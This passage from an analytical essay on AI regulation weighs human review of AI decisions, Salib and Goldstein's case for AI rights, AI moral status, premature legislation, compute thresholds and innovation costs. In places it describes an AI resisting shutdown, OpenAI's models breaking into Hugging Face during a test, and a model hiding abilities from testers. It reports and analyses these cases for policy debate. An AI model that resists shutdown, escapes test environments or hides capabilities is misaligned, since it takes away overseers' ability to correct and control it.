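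Neither rule helps much if the person simply agrees with the machine. Gervais cites research showing that people tend to follow a machine's suggestions. Suppose an AI system recommends 120 dismissals and a manager approves them all in an hour, spending 30 seconds on each. The workers are hardly better off than if the system had acted alone. The British superintelligence bill disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in precursor skills, and an employment law could do the same. It could require that the reviewer look at evidence other than the AI's score, have the authority to refuse, and write down reasons. Part of the aim would be to make employers spend more time on each decision.

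Legislators also have to decide whether a reservation is temporary. Gervais would limit the use of AI in bail and sentencing until someone shows that the systems are free of bias. Under that rule, a good enough system could replace the judge. Someone who thinks that only a fellow human has the standing to send a person to prison would want a permanent rule, however accurate the systems became.

### Negative human rights as a legal duty

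In 2023 Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky proposed using negative human rights as the basis for regulating advanced AI and for the safety limits that engineers build into it. Negative rights are rights not to have something done to you, such as being killed, tortured or enslaved. AI producers would have a legal duty to prevent their systems from violating these rights.

Negative rights suit this purpose for two reasons. First, most governments have already accepted them in treaties, so legislators wouldn't have to invent a new ethical code and persuade the world to adopt it, which Gervais thinks is impossible. Second, an AI system that is unsure what to do can usually respect these rights by doing nothing. A system required to promote everyone's welfare would have no such safe default, and might even interfere in people's lives for their own good.

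But doing nothing can also cause harm, as with Gervais's car with no brakes, which will hit someone whatever it does. Human rights treaties also bind mainly governments, so each country would have to pass a law that applied the duty to companies and specified how much prevention was enough. A producer that had to prevent every violation might never release a general-purpose model, while a duty to take only reasonable care would differ little from ordinary negligence law.

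Negative rights also do little to protect human standing, because a company could replace every judge, manager and songwriter with AI without killing, torturing or enslaving anyone.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Some scholars have also proposed negative rights for AI, such as a right not to be turned off. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think this is the wrong kind of right. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. Sympathy for machines is not their reason. They would rather delay powerful AI agents until someone can make them reliably safe, but they doubt that a ban would work worldwide.

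They consider a capable AI whose goals differ from ours. Humans would prefer to switch it off or reprogram it, because it uses resources and produces nothing they want. The AI can predict this and has reason to resist, since being switched off would defeat its goal, whatever that is. Humans then have a stronger reason to act first, which the AI can also predict.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The table illustrates this with example payoffs, which are not Salib and Goldstein's own. The first figure in each pair is the payoff to humans.

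| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1. Each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be turned off would also fail. Humans could not credibly promise to respect that right, especially as AI became more capable, and the right would benefit the AI only by making humans correspondingly worse off. The two sides also could not rely on a court to enforce a peace treaty, because a serious breach might leave no one to bring a lawsuit.

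An ordinary contract is small enough to enforce. Humans might give an AI some computing power to use for its own goals, and in return it might provide a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain, and they can trade again the next year. Suppose future trade is worth 5 to each side, provided neither attacks. Peace is now worth 8 to each, while a side that expects peace would get only 4 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein compare this with the way trade discourages wars between countries.

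In this example, trade reduces how much trust peace requires, but the danger remains because a side that expects an attack should still attack. If humans think the AI will keep the peace with probability *q*, holding back is worth 8*q* on average and attacking is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is above 20%. If trade were worth only 1.5 instead of 5, *q* would have to be above about 67%. In the original game, attacking is better however high *q* is.

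The argument therefore depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they will for longer than many people expect, because even when AI is better at most tasks, humans may be better at a few valuable ones. A side that is better at everything can also gain from trade by leaving some work to the other and spending its time on what it does best. But a stronger AI also has less to fear from a fight. If it could defeat humanity with few losses and take resources worth 20 in the example, a peace worth 8 would not deter it. Salib and Goldstein list moderate power among the conditions for the conflict they model, and the proposal looks weakest for superintelligence, the kind of AI the British and American bans are meant to stop.

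The rights could also help cause that situation. An AI that owns property and signs contracts can grow rich, and AI Frontiers warns that it might use its wealth to gain power at everyone else's expense. Copying makes this worse, since a company could create as many digital persons as its computers could run. Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't depend on giving AI the vote, which limits this danger, but a rich AI could still buy influence.

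Gervais says fines wouldn't work on an AI. *AI Frontiers* replies that an AI agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so it has a reason to avoid losing them even if it feels nothing. Researchers could partly test this by giving AI agents small budgets under enforceable rules and seeing whether the threat of a penalty changed what they did. *AI Frontiers* recommends small trials of this kind. It also recommends replacing general bans on AI personhood with narrower bans on things such as AI voting. It mentions barring AI from bank accounts too, which would rule out most of the trade that Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

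Another objection to AI rights is that they would help companies escape blame. A legislature could address this by keeping the developer and the owner liable alongside the AI. Supporters and opponents of AI rights would then disagree mainly about whether owning property makes AI easier or harder to control.

### Whether human priority wrongs AI

The moral objection to these laws is that, if some AI systems have interests, always putting humans first may be unjust to them. AI Frontiers names Jeff Sebo and Robert Long among the experts who think AI might be conscious now or become so, and asks whether it would then be important to avoid neglecting or abusing it, as people try to do with animals. Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". In April its researchers reported finding structures inside the model that resemble emotions and affect its behaviour, though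 they cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

One reply is that the beings in question probably don't exist yet, which is a good reason not to give rights to today's chatbots but doesn't justify a permanent law about every future system. Claggett's reply does cover future systems, because he believes only humans bear God's image. That will persuade people who share his faith, but a legislature that wants broader support needs another argument.

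Supporters of personhood bans can also point out that protection does not require personhood. Many countries punish cruelty to animals, although animals cannot own property or sign contracts. A state could likewise refuse AI legal personhood and still forbid people to make it suffer, if AI turned out to be capable of suffering. Laws that also declare all AI non-sentient are a problem because they deny that there is anything to protect. Britain has a standing committee to advise Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops, and The Regulatory Review offers this as a model for AI.

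Safety is a separate reason to give humans priority, and it applies even if AI has interests. A person may defend herself against an attacker whose life matters as much as hers, and by the same reasoning people could shut down a conscious AI that threatened them. This justifies a kill switch for emergencies, but it doesn't justify ignoring the interests of a harmless system. Gervais's first principle would require a switch on harmless systems too, and wouldn't limit when people may use it.

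The ability to copy AI in large numbers complicates any promise of equal treatment. If each copy of a conscious AI counted as much as a person, a company could create a million of them in a week and outvote a city. This is a strong argument against giving AI political rights, but a much weaker one against a rule that nobody may cause a copy needless pain. All million copies could benefit from that rule, and the city's voters would lose only the freedom to cause such pain.

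Critics cited by *The Regulatory Review* suspect that some companies already encourage uncertainty about AI consciousness to deflect oversight, and a developer could one day contest a shutdown order by claiming to defend its model's interests. An independent guardian could represent the model instead. Salib and Goldstein do not want safety to depend on first settling whether AI is conscious, a question they think raises intractable problems. They argue that giving AI contract and property rights for the sake of humans would also protect AI wellbeing, if it exists.

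## The objection that legislating now is premature

Some critics of precautionary AI laws accept that AI will do harm and that the law will have to respond, but think it is too early to legislate. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the American legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that good policy comes from experience, and that lawmakers are "far more likely to err by acting rashly" than by waiting too long. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) develops the argument with examples that go back to the printing press. Both scholars would let courts apply existing law while everyone learns what AI does.

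### Guesses that harden into rules

Dickinson starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among its members. To write an ideal rule for self-driving cars, a legislature would have to understand sensors and software, as well as how much risk people in each town will accept, how they behave in traffic and what their roads are like. Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people have to make a choice. Dickinson points out that after at least a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for people, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) today.

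Governments limit how much people may drink before driving without having had to settle that question first. Hayek's point is strongest against laws that try to strike an exact balance, such as limits on how much data an app may share. To apply the break-even condition, a regulator only has to know whether the probability of harm is above a certain level. But drafters need detailed knowledge to decide what a ban should cover. A ban based on ControlAI's precursor skills might cover a bank's trading software, the kind of mistake Dickinson would expect.

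Such mistakes can last. Early laws, in Dickinson's words, "ossify guesses into rules and punish deviation". Companies arrange their business around a rule, and people who earn a living from compliance then have a reason to defend it. Agencies could update the details, but American rule-making involves so many analyses, reviews and likely lawsuits that officials often avoid it. A rule in one large market can also spread to others. Dickinson and Frazier cite California's flammability standard for furniture fabric, which in effect became national and led to widespread use of potentially toxic flame retardants.

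That example is also an argument against waiting. A state can rewrite a flammability standard, but it can't easily remove the chemicals from sofas that people already own. Technologies, like statutes, can become hard to remove, and an economy that depends on AI would find it as hard to give up as coal, a comparison Arbel and colleagues make. Dickinson and Frazier would have to show that a mistaken law is harder to undo than a mistaken dependence on AI, even though a legislature can repeal a law by a vote, however hard that vote is to win.

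Dickinson also thinks that regulators who know little about a new technology have to rely on the companies that make it, which then shape the rules. In 2018 California's legislature rushed through a privacy law to head off a stricter ballot initiative, relying partly on language from lobbyists. Waiting wouldn't obviously help. Regulators might build their own expertise in five years, but AI companies would probably also have more money and influence by then.

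### What the historical examples show

Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. His four main examples support different conclusions, and not all of them have much to do with timing.

The Catholic Church at first hailed printing as a "divine art". Once Protestant reformers were using it too, the Church required approval before publication and drew up an index of forbidden books. The English Crown licensed printers and censored their work in advance. Both claimed to be protecting the public while protecting their own power, and any AI law that gives ministers emergency powers could be abused in the same way. But Dickinson also explains that the Crown stopped relying on punishment after publication because, by the time officials found a seditious pamphlet, too many copies were already in circulation. The Crown's aim was bad, but its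 reasoning about copies applies equally to an AI model whose files anyone can download.

In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. After Senate hearings, publishers adopted a strict code of their own to avoid regulation, and it constrained American comics for decades. The threat of a law, based on one expert's confident claims, was enough to do this damage. That is a good reason to examine the evidence behind a warning, though society could have observed and corrected the harm Wertham feared.

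The elevator is a weaker example. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in 1854, and a New York department store installed the first passenger elevator in 1857, then removed it because customers refused to ride in it. Courts handled early accidents under the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislatures later added detailed rules, some of them silly. Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. But New York passed its law in 1919, 62 years after that first installation, so haste can't explain it. Other elevator statutes of the period required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are much easier to defend.

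The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act best supports Dickinson's argument. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish people who hacked into sensitive computer systems, and in 1996 extended it to almost any machine connected to the internet. The act also forbade "exceeding authorized access". Once computers were common at work, an employee who broke company policy by checking her personal email might have been breaking federal law. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, when it ruled six to three in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for personal reasons. The phrases "precursor characteristics" in the American superintelligence bill and "circumvent" in the British one could cause similar problems.

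This example doesn't fit Dickinson's remedy very well, however. He favors broad standards that courts interpret case by case, rather than narrow rules about particular technologies. The phrase in the 1986 act was broad, and courts interpreting it case by case disagreed with one another for decades.

### Leaving AI to the courts

Courts can often apply existing law to AI without new legislation. Defamation law, for example, has never required a human to have composed the false statement. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had been in prison for bribery. According to Dickinson, the developer in such a case would be liable if a defective design caused the error, or if the developer learned of the error and kept publishing it despite being able to correct it. Similarly, when a self-driving car crashes, the manufacturer is liable for defects and the driver for carelessness.

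Courts can also deal with systems nobody fully understands. They can presume that a defendant was careless if the accident is of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness. In the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, a federal court let the claims go ahead in 2013 although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software bug. Dickinson also mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and AI systems that do the same task. Suppose humans do 90% of the driving and crash ten times per million miles, while AI does the rest and crashes five times per million miles. The weighted average is 9.5 crashes, so the AI counts as reasonable.

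All of these methods depend on ordinary accidents. Cars crash often and almost everyone survives, so courts gradually learn what careful design looks like. A first loss of control over AI would have no average to compare it with, and a judge would have no experience to show that such events normally happen only through carelessness. Dickinson's AI examples are mostly defamation, car crashes and deceptive websites, where a court can usually award compensation.

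Existing law has gaps even for smaller incidents. Raus wants the authorities to enforce existing law when an AI system breaks into a network. In the United States, that law is largely the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a prosecutor using that provision would have had to show that some person intended the break-in. Hugging Face might still have been able to sue for negligence.

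Dickinson and Frazier reply that the slowness of courts can be a virtue if the alternative is to lock in mistakes, and that lawsuits bring out facts no legislature could have predicted. They would accept targeted, temporary statutes alongside the common law where "truly novel, systemic risks emerge". Supporters of a superintelligence ban could say that superintelligence poses such a risk. The two sides would then disagree about whether a risk has emerged when researchers have good reason to expect it, or only after it has hurt someone.

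### Dangers that regulators cannot identify

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the law professor John McGinnis objects specifically to laws against existential risk. He argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable, and would therefore hold back AI in general. He would rather subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, and expects this work to build up knowledge of the dangers. He also argues that a national law might help hostile countries and that nobody could verify compliance with an international one.

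An official who awarded those subsidies would face the problem McGinnis describes, because she would have to tell safe research from dangerous research. A mistaken subsidy does less damage than a mistaken ban, so his proposal still has an advantage, but it could let dangerous work continue alongside the safe work. His chapter also came out four months before ChatGPT. The sponsors of both 2026 bills think they can name at least one dangerous line of research, the use of AI to build better AI without human direction. Ganglani's example of a coding agent that tests its own work suggests that naming this research is easier than defining its limits.

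Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, criticises the method behind the EU's AI Act. As AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) explains, the Act sorts applications by the risk regulators expect from them. Makers of high-risk applications must go through testing and approval before selling them, while makers of low-risk ones have lighter duties. This approach developed around earlier "big data" systems. A regulator can list most of what might go wrong with software that scores loan applicants, but this is harder for generative models, which are complex, changing systems used in complex, changing societies. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) concludes that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know beforehand, and that some harm is inevitable while society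 learns. She would regulate particular uses instead.

A badly fitting rule can also remove the benefit of a technology. Howell's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* gives the example of a rule that kept early motor cars to walking pace by requiring a man with a red flag to walk ahead of them. Another AEI essay warns that such rules may give people a false sense of security.

Howell's argument works well against rules that depend on a list of foreseeable harms, including the state laws that require a company to explain in advance how it would recognise a dangerous model. It has much less force against a shutdown switch or a cap on computing power, since neither depends on predicting what a model will do. Uncertainty alone also doesn't justify her conclusion, because if nobody can foresee the harms, nobody can be sure they will be small enough to learn from. Tokson starts from the same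 uncertainty and concludes that governments should act now.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who used to write as AI Snake Oil, think that AI will change society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Before a new ability affects the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. *At a Glance*, the pair's guide to their essays up to August 2026, also lists the claim that no capability threshold will bring sudden impacts.

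If this is right, legislators have time to watch and respond. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) uses a similar argument against a report by experts advising California. According to the review, "sudden leaps" in ability were central to the experts' case for safeguards in advance, yet the harms they listed were much like those people had debated for years in connection with the internet. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that gradual impact doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, since a technology could spread slowly and still behave unlike any earlier one.

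Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow diffusion for only part of their argument. In their latest statement on policy, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they use it to explain why AI has not yet transformed the job market. They accept that it offers no protection from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse they rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying researchers to report security flaws, and testing the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. They point out that automated tools have for years been finding software flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and benefited greatly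 from using the tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The American superintelligence bill has at least the first feature and arguably the second, but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a practical objection, that restrictions would gain little time. Nuclear controls could work because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and freely available models are only months behind the best. They expect governments to respond by demanding ever stricter controls, and ask supporters where they would stop. Aguirre would dispute the comparison with uranium, because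 only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

Their alternative also requires passing laws in advance. They say that governments must legislate and pay for resilience, and a DNA-screening law would have to be in force before an attack to prevent it. These laws would address society's weak points rather than AI companies. Some of them would help if an AI system escaped control, since a well-defended hospital is harder for any attacker to break into. It is much less clear what would allow a country to recover from a system that could defeat its government. A model can also be dangerous before it spreads through the economy, as when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a test.

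### Compute thresholds and the SB 1047 veto

Compute thresholds are a good test of the claim that early definitions go out of date. Dickinson and Frazier argue that a threshold meant for a few of the largest models will soon cover many more, as ordinary training runs grow. A threshold can also miss the models that matter most. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, found that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Raising the threshold would address Dickinson and Frazier's objection but make it more likely to miss a model like GPT-5.

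California's legislature faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. An earlier version also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above the threshold. Political pressure had led to that clause's removal by the summer, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, warning that "[s]maller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted. Taken alone, that warning is a reason to cover more models rather than none, and the removed clause might have met part of his objection.

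A year later California enacted SB 53, the transparency law that New York and Illinois later copied. It still uses size as its threshold and leaves smaller models to future legislation. Because the law mainly requires disclosure, a badly placed threshold does limited damage. Some companies do unnecessary paperwork, and some models escape scrutiny. Under the Sanders-Casar pause, the same mistake would stop work on a harmless model while a more dangerous one went ahead. The case for waiting until lawmakers have a better measure is therefore much stronger against a pause than against a reporting law.

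### Laws that expire or adjust

Waiting for evidence also requires somebody to collect it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has favoured passing transparency laws first, so that legislators can use what they reveal to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that almost three years passed between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and SB 53, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. The evidence may also be incomplete. The American state laws might miss events like the Hugging Face break-in, and LawAI, a legal research institute, warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that Europe's reporting duty has important limits.

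If legislators insist on passing a statute, Dickinson and Frazier would make it less rigid with a sunset clause, a sunrise clause and a retrospective review. A sunrise clause delays the law until certain conditions hold, such as the agency having enough expertise to enforce it. A retrospective review requires someone to check later whether the law worked, using measures the legislature chose at the start.

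A sunset clause is the best answer to the objection that early laws become hard to repeal. Suppose a law costs 2 units a year, with one unit again equal to 1% of a year's national income, and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cause a permanent loss of 1,000. Suppose also that any catastrophe would come within four years, after which everyone could see that the law was unnecessary. If the law expires then, it has cost 8, and it was worth passing if the chance of catastrophe was above 1.6%. If inertia keeps it in force for twenty years, it costs 40, and it was worth passing only if the chance was above 8%. The advantage disappears if legislators renew the law out of habit, or if the evidence is no clearer after four years than before. A deadlocked legislature could also let a necessary law lapse. Adding a sunset clause to either superintelligence bill would remove much of Dickinson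 and Frazier's objection to permanence.

They propose the sunrise clause because audits and disclosures achieve little if officials can't evaluate them. Supporters of early legislation could use such a clause differently. Congress could pass strict duties now that would take effect only when an independent test showed, for example, that a model could copy itself to other computers and resist removal. Companies would bear little cost before then, and legislators wouldn't have to write a law in an emergency. This would also answer the complaint that courts act only after harm. But the legislature would have to choose the test in advance, which again requires foresight, and a capable model might hide the ability from its testers.

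Letting regulators change the thresholds addresses the complaint about outdated numbers if the regulators act quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act's yearly updates might be frequent enough, but the joint resolution that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires could easily take longer than a generation of models lasts. Dickinson would also expect an agency to delay updates for fear of lawsuits.

A legislature could avoid that delay with a trigger that adjusts automatically. It might set the threshold at one tenth of the largest training run any company reported the year before. If the record was 5 × 10^26 operations, the law would cover models above 5 × 10^25, and if the record rose tenfold, so would the threshold. The law would keep applying to roughly the leading companies, and the wide margin would make it less likely to miss a strong model that used somewhat less compute than its predecessor. But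 after that tenfold rise, the law would no longer cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, even though the model was no safer than before.

None of these adjustments would cover the small, specialised model that worried Newsom. To cover it, the law would have to measure what a model can do. A clause later removed from SB 1047 tried to do this by comparing models' performance. But a company might not know whether such a clause applied until it had finished training its model, and a model built only to design pathogens could do badly on a general comparison. Regulators would need a separate test for each danger and would miss any they had not thought of.

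## The objection that precaution holds back innovation

Even a well-timed and carefully drafted law can do more harm than good, because people lose the benefits the restricted technology would have brought. This loss is usually the largest part of *c*, the cost of a law in the break-even condition. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and the economist James Broughel of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute think that supporters of precaution overlook most of this loss.

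### Permission by default

Thierer would let people build and sell new technology without permission and leave the law to deal with harm when it happens. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft essay for the Technology Liberation Front blog, he keeps a role for courts, product recalls and consumer protection.

The harm done by making inventors prove safety first is hard to see. Reporters can find the victims of a dangerous medicine that a regulator approved, but patients who die because a good one was held back never learn that a treatment was possible. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), Broughel gives the example of golden rice, engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, European rules on genetically modified crops kept it off the market for up to ten years, and he thinks countless people in poor countries died because of the delay. Others dispute that the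 rules caused the delay. Stone and Glover (2016), in *Disembedding Grain*, pointed to poor yields in field trials.

Thierer also thinks that nobody can prove a new technology safe in advance, because engineers find many faults only once people use the product. A rule that withholds permission until there is evidence of safety can therefore stop anyone from gathering that evidence. In 2017, Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* reduced the principle to "Never do anything for the first time."

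This is a good argument against requiring complete proof, as the Hawaii bill does, but a weaker one against testing in stages. Drug companies test a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds, and learn from each trial before they sell it. Thierer also quotes Wilbur Wright on the need to accept danger, but Wright was mainly risking his own life.

Thierer would still impose the strictest controls where the possible harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and he thinks autonomous weapons meet this test. Superintelligence might meet it too, because the criteria are joined by "or" and extinction is irreversible and catastrophic, however unlikely. But he justifies the exception for weapons by saying that their dangers are abundantly clear, which suggests that he wants firm evidence as well as severe possible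 harm.

Broughel makes a similar exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that made it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. Otherwise he prefers resilience, by which he means letting markets make society richer and so better able to cope when things go wrong. He supports this with a table of eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence. He judges resilience the better strategy in four of them, and says either resilience or prevention might be better in the other four. But the first four are cases where the technology is impossible or harmless, or where no policy would work. Wherever the danger is real and a policy could reduce it, he leaves the choice open. Counting scenarios also gives a harmless outcome the same weight as extinction.

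### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration has adopted much of this view as official policy. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), the president wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's attempt to "paralyze this industry". Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

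Section 3 of the order sets up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to help decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

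Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, hours before it was due to start, according to The Washington Times (2026). The earlier draft would have had the government screen models before release, also on a voluntary basis. The signed version explicitly bars turning the scheme into a licensing requirement.

Thirty days is a short delay. Losing a whole month's sales would cost the company in the earlier example about $167 million, and the real loss would probably be much smaller because customers could keep using its older models. But the company could also avoid the delay by staying out of the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria are narrow in that they concern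 only cyber abilities, so they would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Clause 3(c) is also narrower than its wording might suggest, because it limits only how officials can interpret one section of an executive order. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law or remove powers that agencies have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The administration has therefore used compulsion against a particular model even though it refuses to license models in advance. Companies may find such orders harder to plan for than a published licensing rule, and Thierer himself complains that vague precaution leaves innovators unsure of what they face.

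### Measured effects of earlier rules

Thierer and Broughel argue mostly from principle and example, but economists have measured the harm some regulations do. The most relevant to software is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually get about a third less benefit from apps. Many of the apps that left had few users, but nobody can tell at launch which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches removes some future successes.

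Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in European and American technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to America, the weekly number of European deals fell by about 18%, and the average amount raised in a deal by about 40%. Their data cover only the first few months after the change. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison overstates the worldwide loss, because that money lowers the European figures and raises the American ones.

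The GDPR applies to a company of two people as well as to Google, and compliance takes up a much bigger share of a small company's budget. The Californian, New York and Illinois laws place their main duties on large developers, which can easily afford lawyers. Such a law would affect an app maker only indirectly, for example if a licence delayed the model its product depended on. The GDPR results are therefore a much better guide to a law as broad as the Hawaii bill than to those three laws.

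French labour law imposes many extra duties on companies once they have 50 employees. A company with 48 employees therefore has less reason to develop a product if the growth would push it over the threshold. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021) used administrative data on French companies and found that the share that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. They estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by a little over 5%, mostly because companies innovate less rather than because there are fewer of them. The loss was in incremental improvements rather than radical inventions.

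An AI company with revenue just below the state laws' $500 million threshold might hold back in the same way, or a developer might stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations. Since only a few companies are near either threshold, the total effect should be much smaller than in France, where thousands of employers are near the threshold. The result on radical inventions is also somewhat reassuring about laws that mainly require paperwork, but not about a ban, which would forbid the invention itself.

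The closest comparison with licensing is American drug regulation. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that a new medicine was effective as well as safe before selling it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the change. The number fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed the whole fall to the new law. He found little sign that the drugs that still appeared were better on average.

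Later researchers doubted that the law explained all of the fall in new drugs, partly because the decline had started before 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not have the same law. Between 1960 and 1970 the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If other causes account for a threefold fall in both countries, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than Peltzman's.

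Drug approval is slow because trials on patients take years. The AI proposals so far involve weeks or months of tests, so they should hold back innovation less, unless the law requires a proof of safety that nobody knows how to give. If the Sanders-Casar approval rule required such a proof, it would hold back innovation far more than the 1962 law did. It is too early to measure the effects of the frontier AI laws, since California's has been in force for less than a year and New York's has not yet taken effect.

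### Why slower adoption can be better

The studies measure what regulation costs, but innovation can also arrive too quickly. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their model works as follows:

1. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, whose output grows faster.
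2. The new technology may have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at the start, but if it does, the disaster comes at a random date.
3. The disaster damages every sector that uses the new technology, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology has become. Some of these sectors can return to the old technology and some cannot.
4. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will never be one.

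Suppose a sector produces *O* with the old technology and *N* with the new one. In a simple version of the model, it should switch when

*N* − *O* > *m* × *k* × [*O*/*a* + (*d* − 1) × *N*/*b*]

The left side is the sector's gain this year. On the right, *m* is the current chance per year of a disaster, *k* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and the bracket is what the sector would lose for good. *O*/*a* is today's value of the output the old technology would have gone on producing, where *a* is the discount rate (the yearly rate at which people value the future less than the present) minus the old technology's growth rate. The other term is the value of the lasting damage in excess of the new technology's output, where *d* is the damage as a multiple of that output and *b* is the discount rate minus the new technology's growth rate.

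Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance that the new technology is disastrous at 20%, with an average wait of 20 years for the disaster. They assume that half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. With a discount rate of 4%, and annual growth of 2% under the old technology and 2.6% under the new one, it is best in their model to take about 40 years to adopt the new technology everywhere. If growth under the new technology is 3.8% instead, the best adoption time rises to almost 60 years.

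A better technology should take longer to spread if the damage it could do is large. At the faster growth rate, *b* is 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.4, so lasting damage counts seven times as much. Waiting also sacrifices little output, because rapid growth makes future output worth nearly as much as present output. The slowdown affects the later sectors most. On the same figures, the formula implies that the least dangerous sectors should switch sooner under faster growth, after about 9 years instead of about 18. Where damage is small, faster growth makes earlier adoption better.

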